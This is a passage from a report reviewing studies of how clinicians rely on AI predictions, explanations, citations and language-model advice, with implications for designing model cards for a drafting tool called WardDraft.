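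Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how that changed with a model.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy lost to the biased model, although they should have exposed its bias. Chance could account for that recovery (95% interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). Without explanations, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as a sound one raised it. A hospital would therefore gain more by keeping biased models out than by helping clinicians use good ones better.

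A highlighted area on one X-ray cannot show that a model overcalls pneumonia in a whole group of patients, but a table of results by group could, if the developer tested those groups and somebody read the table. The trial did not give clinicians such a table, so it did not directly test whether they would use one.

Nicolson and colleagues at Oxford studied trust and reliance separately. Nine sonographers and one junior doctor in obstetrics estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of the model's training images.

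| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Share of estimates that agreed with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", out of 5 | Not asked | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in their own estimates, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate greatly reduced participants' error. The explanation made no significant difference to error, trust or reliance, although it slightly raised participants' confidence in their own estimates. The effects varied widely between people. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. The researchers could not predict who would benefit from age, experience or earlier opinions of AI.

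Ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The participants also had more reason than usual to defer to the model, because sonographers normally measure the fetus and have no training in judging its age by eye. Even so, they deferred too little. The model's average error was 9.4 days, and copying its estimate every time would have given a smaller error than the group's. A card that gave the average errors of the model and of sonographers judging by eye might have persuaded them to defer more.

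Ewals and colleagues found that explanations can reduce trust. Half of the radiologists in their study saw the size, solidity and margins of each nodule beside the prediction, and by the end trusted the tool less than they had after the tutorial. Some had noticed that the tool gave different predictions for nodules with similar features. The researchers think this loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the model's performance may have been inconsistent.

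Some designers would rather hide unreliable output than explain it. The AI experts in the Dutch interviews favoured this approach, asking for software that blocks use on patients outside a tool's scope. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. When the screen showed inaccurate predictions, they were right in 50% of cases, significantly less often than when they worked alone. When the software withheld those predictions, they were right in 55%. But clinicians new to AI, unlike those with experience of it, also failed more often to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as reassurance. The card for a tool that sometimes withholds predictions should explain what a missing prediction means, and the screen should repeat the explanation.

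### Advice from language models

Fluent written advice is harder to weigh than a risk score, and general training in AI does not fully protect doctors from being misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 points lower than the other half after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The training may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

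Only one of these trials gave physicians an accuracy figure for a language model, and it studied the same problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with added information. This information was the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers based on the average of three language models from different families. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the added information scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

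This is the most encouraging result so far, but the accuracy figure probably contributed little to it. The figure was the same in all six cases, so it could make physicians more cautious in general but could not show them which three recommendations were wrong, as the traffic light could. According to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light turned red when the other models' confidence fell below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange when it was higher but short of 100%, and green when they all agreed. The accuracy figure was also far too high for these recommendations, because it described ChatGPT's usual performance and the researchers had altered half of them.

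To measure the effect of the accuracy figure alone, researchers would need four trial groups: no addition, the figure, the traffic light, and both. A vendor that wanted to use the result to support its card would need the group shown only the figure.

Citations are a popular remedy, but they can also make physicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analyses 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a model's advice. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% of the time with one.

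The physicians judged whether a citation supported the answer, so part of the drop may reflect people who already believed an answer seeing support for it in the source. The drop is still large enough to caution against listing "cites its sources" on a card as a safety feature. The card should report how often the cited passage supports the statement and how the developer checked.

Experiments on longer written explanations have had conflicting results. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions for money. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The researchers see this as a fundamental trade-off, but its practical importance depends on the model's accuracy. At those rates, explanations would improve overall accuracy if the AI were right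 more than about 52% of the time, and would add about 2.5 points if it were right 80% of the time. They would still make the AI's mistakes more harmful, which matters most where a single mistake can be grave.

Experienced doctors may be less vulnerable than students. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which persuasive explanations of wrong answers reduced lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. The form of the explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats on radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that 101 radiologists were given 20 real cases each, and that step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice.

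These trials show what clinicians decided but little about how they read the output. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians think aloud over complex cases and asked them about three forms of support: typed conversation with a language model, visual displays of the AI's reasoning, and voice tools such as scribes. In typed conversation, the clinicians mostly used the model to look things up. They scanned the answer, took one detail that confirmed their view and moved on. They engaged more critically with visual displays, which they could inspect and compare quickly, and found voice tools disruptive.

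Clinicians also engaged more deeply when they first wrote a referral note to a specialist and then gave that note to the model as its prompt. They treated the answer more like a colleague's opinion. This suggests that changing how people work with a tool may do more than a paragraph about its limits, but the study had only 12 participants and did not measure accuracy.

Two of the clinicians' dislikes, language about probabilities and layered or nested screens, make a card harder to design. The short summary proposed for WardDraft has both, since it gives an error rate as a range and links each line to a fuller record. The clinicians were reacting to displays about a patient's case, not to information about a product, so the summary may be better received. It should still make sense to a doctor who never follows a link.

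None of these experiments tested a drafting tool, and their methods would not suit one. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises studies that measure reliance as simple agreement with an AI's recommendation, because people often use part of an output and leave the rest. A doctor who keeps most of a draft, rewrites two sentences and misses an omitted blood thinner has relied on it well in some respects and badly in others. To test WardDraft's card, researchers could plant known omissions in drafts about invented patients, give half of the doctors the card's list of what drafts often miss, and count how many omissions each group catches.

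### What clinicians say would win their trust

Survey findings are more encouraging than the experimental results. The company epocrates, which makes a reference app for clinicians, surveyed 519 of them (*Survey*, 2026). Of these, 82% cited lack of trust as a problem with AI and three-quarters worried about accuracy. Lack of transparency was another common concern, and users wanted clearer information about sources and about when not to use AI. The company concludes that clinicians have more trust in systems that are transparent about their sources and open about uncertainty, but it gives no percentage for this. It also has a commercial interest in being the source clinicians trust.

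In the same survey, trust and use were only loosely connected. Roughly seven in ten respondents used AI at work, and 89% of those users cited lack of trust, which implies that only about two-thirds of non-users did. Clinicians who have seen a tool make mistakes may trust it less but keep using it because it saves time. A model card that didn't raise their trust would lose the vendor few users, and raising their trust would not necessarily make anyone safer.

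Physicians' stated wishes also differ from their behaviour on particular points. They ask for references, but supporting references made them more likely to accept wrong answers. They ask for performance data, but in the trial by Kim and colleagues, an AUC and a description of the training data did not significantly change their confidence or decisions. *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, the protocol for a Stanford study of this type, similarly notes that physicians said they preferred explanations, but that explanations had not been shown to affect their decisions overall.

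### Patients and labels

Patients respond to labels more readily than physicians do. Kim and colleagues report that in their earlier pilot, a slightly more detailed description of an AI tool made patients more comfortable with its use in their care and more confident in it. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025), 33 of 42 American patients in online focus groups said, when asked directly, that AI software needs labels.

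*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports a study in which 340 American patients chose between pairs of simulated labels for an AI heart device. Supervision by a clinician, approval by a regulator, high performance and a clear benefit over existing care did most to raise their trust and willingness to use the device. Patients gave less weight to whether the developer had tested it on outside data or only on its own data, a difference that matters a great deal to hospitals, as the first Epic sepsis model showed.
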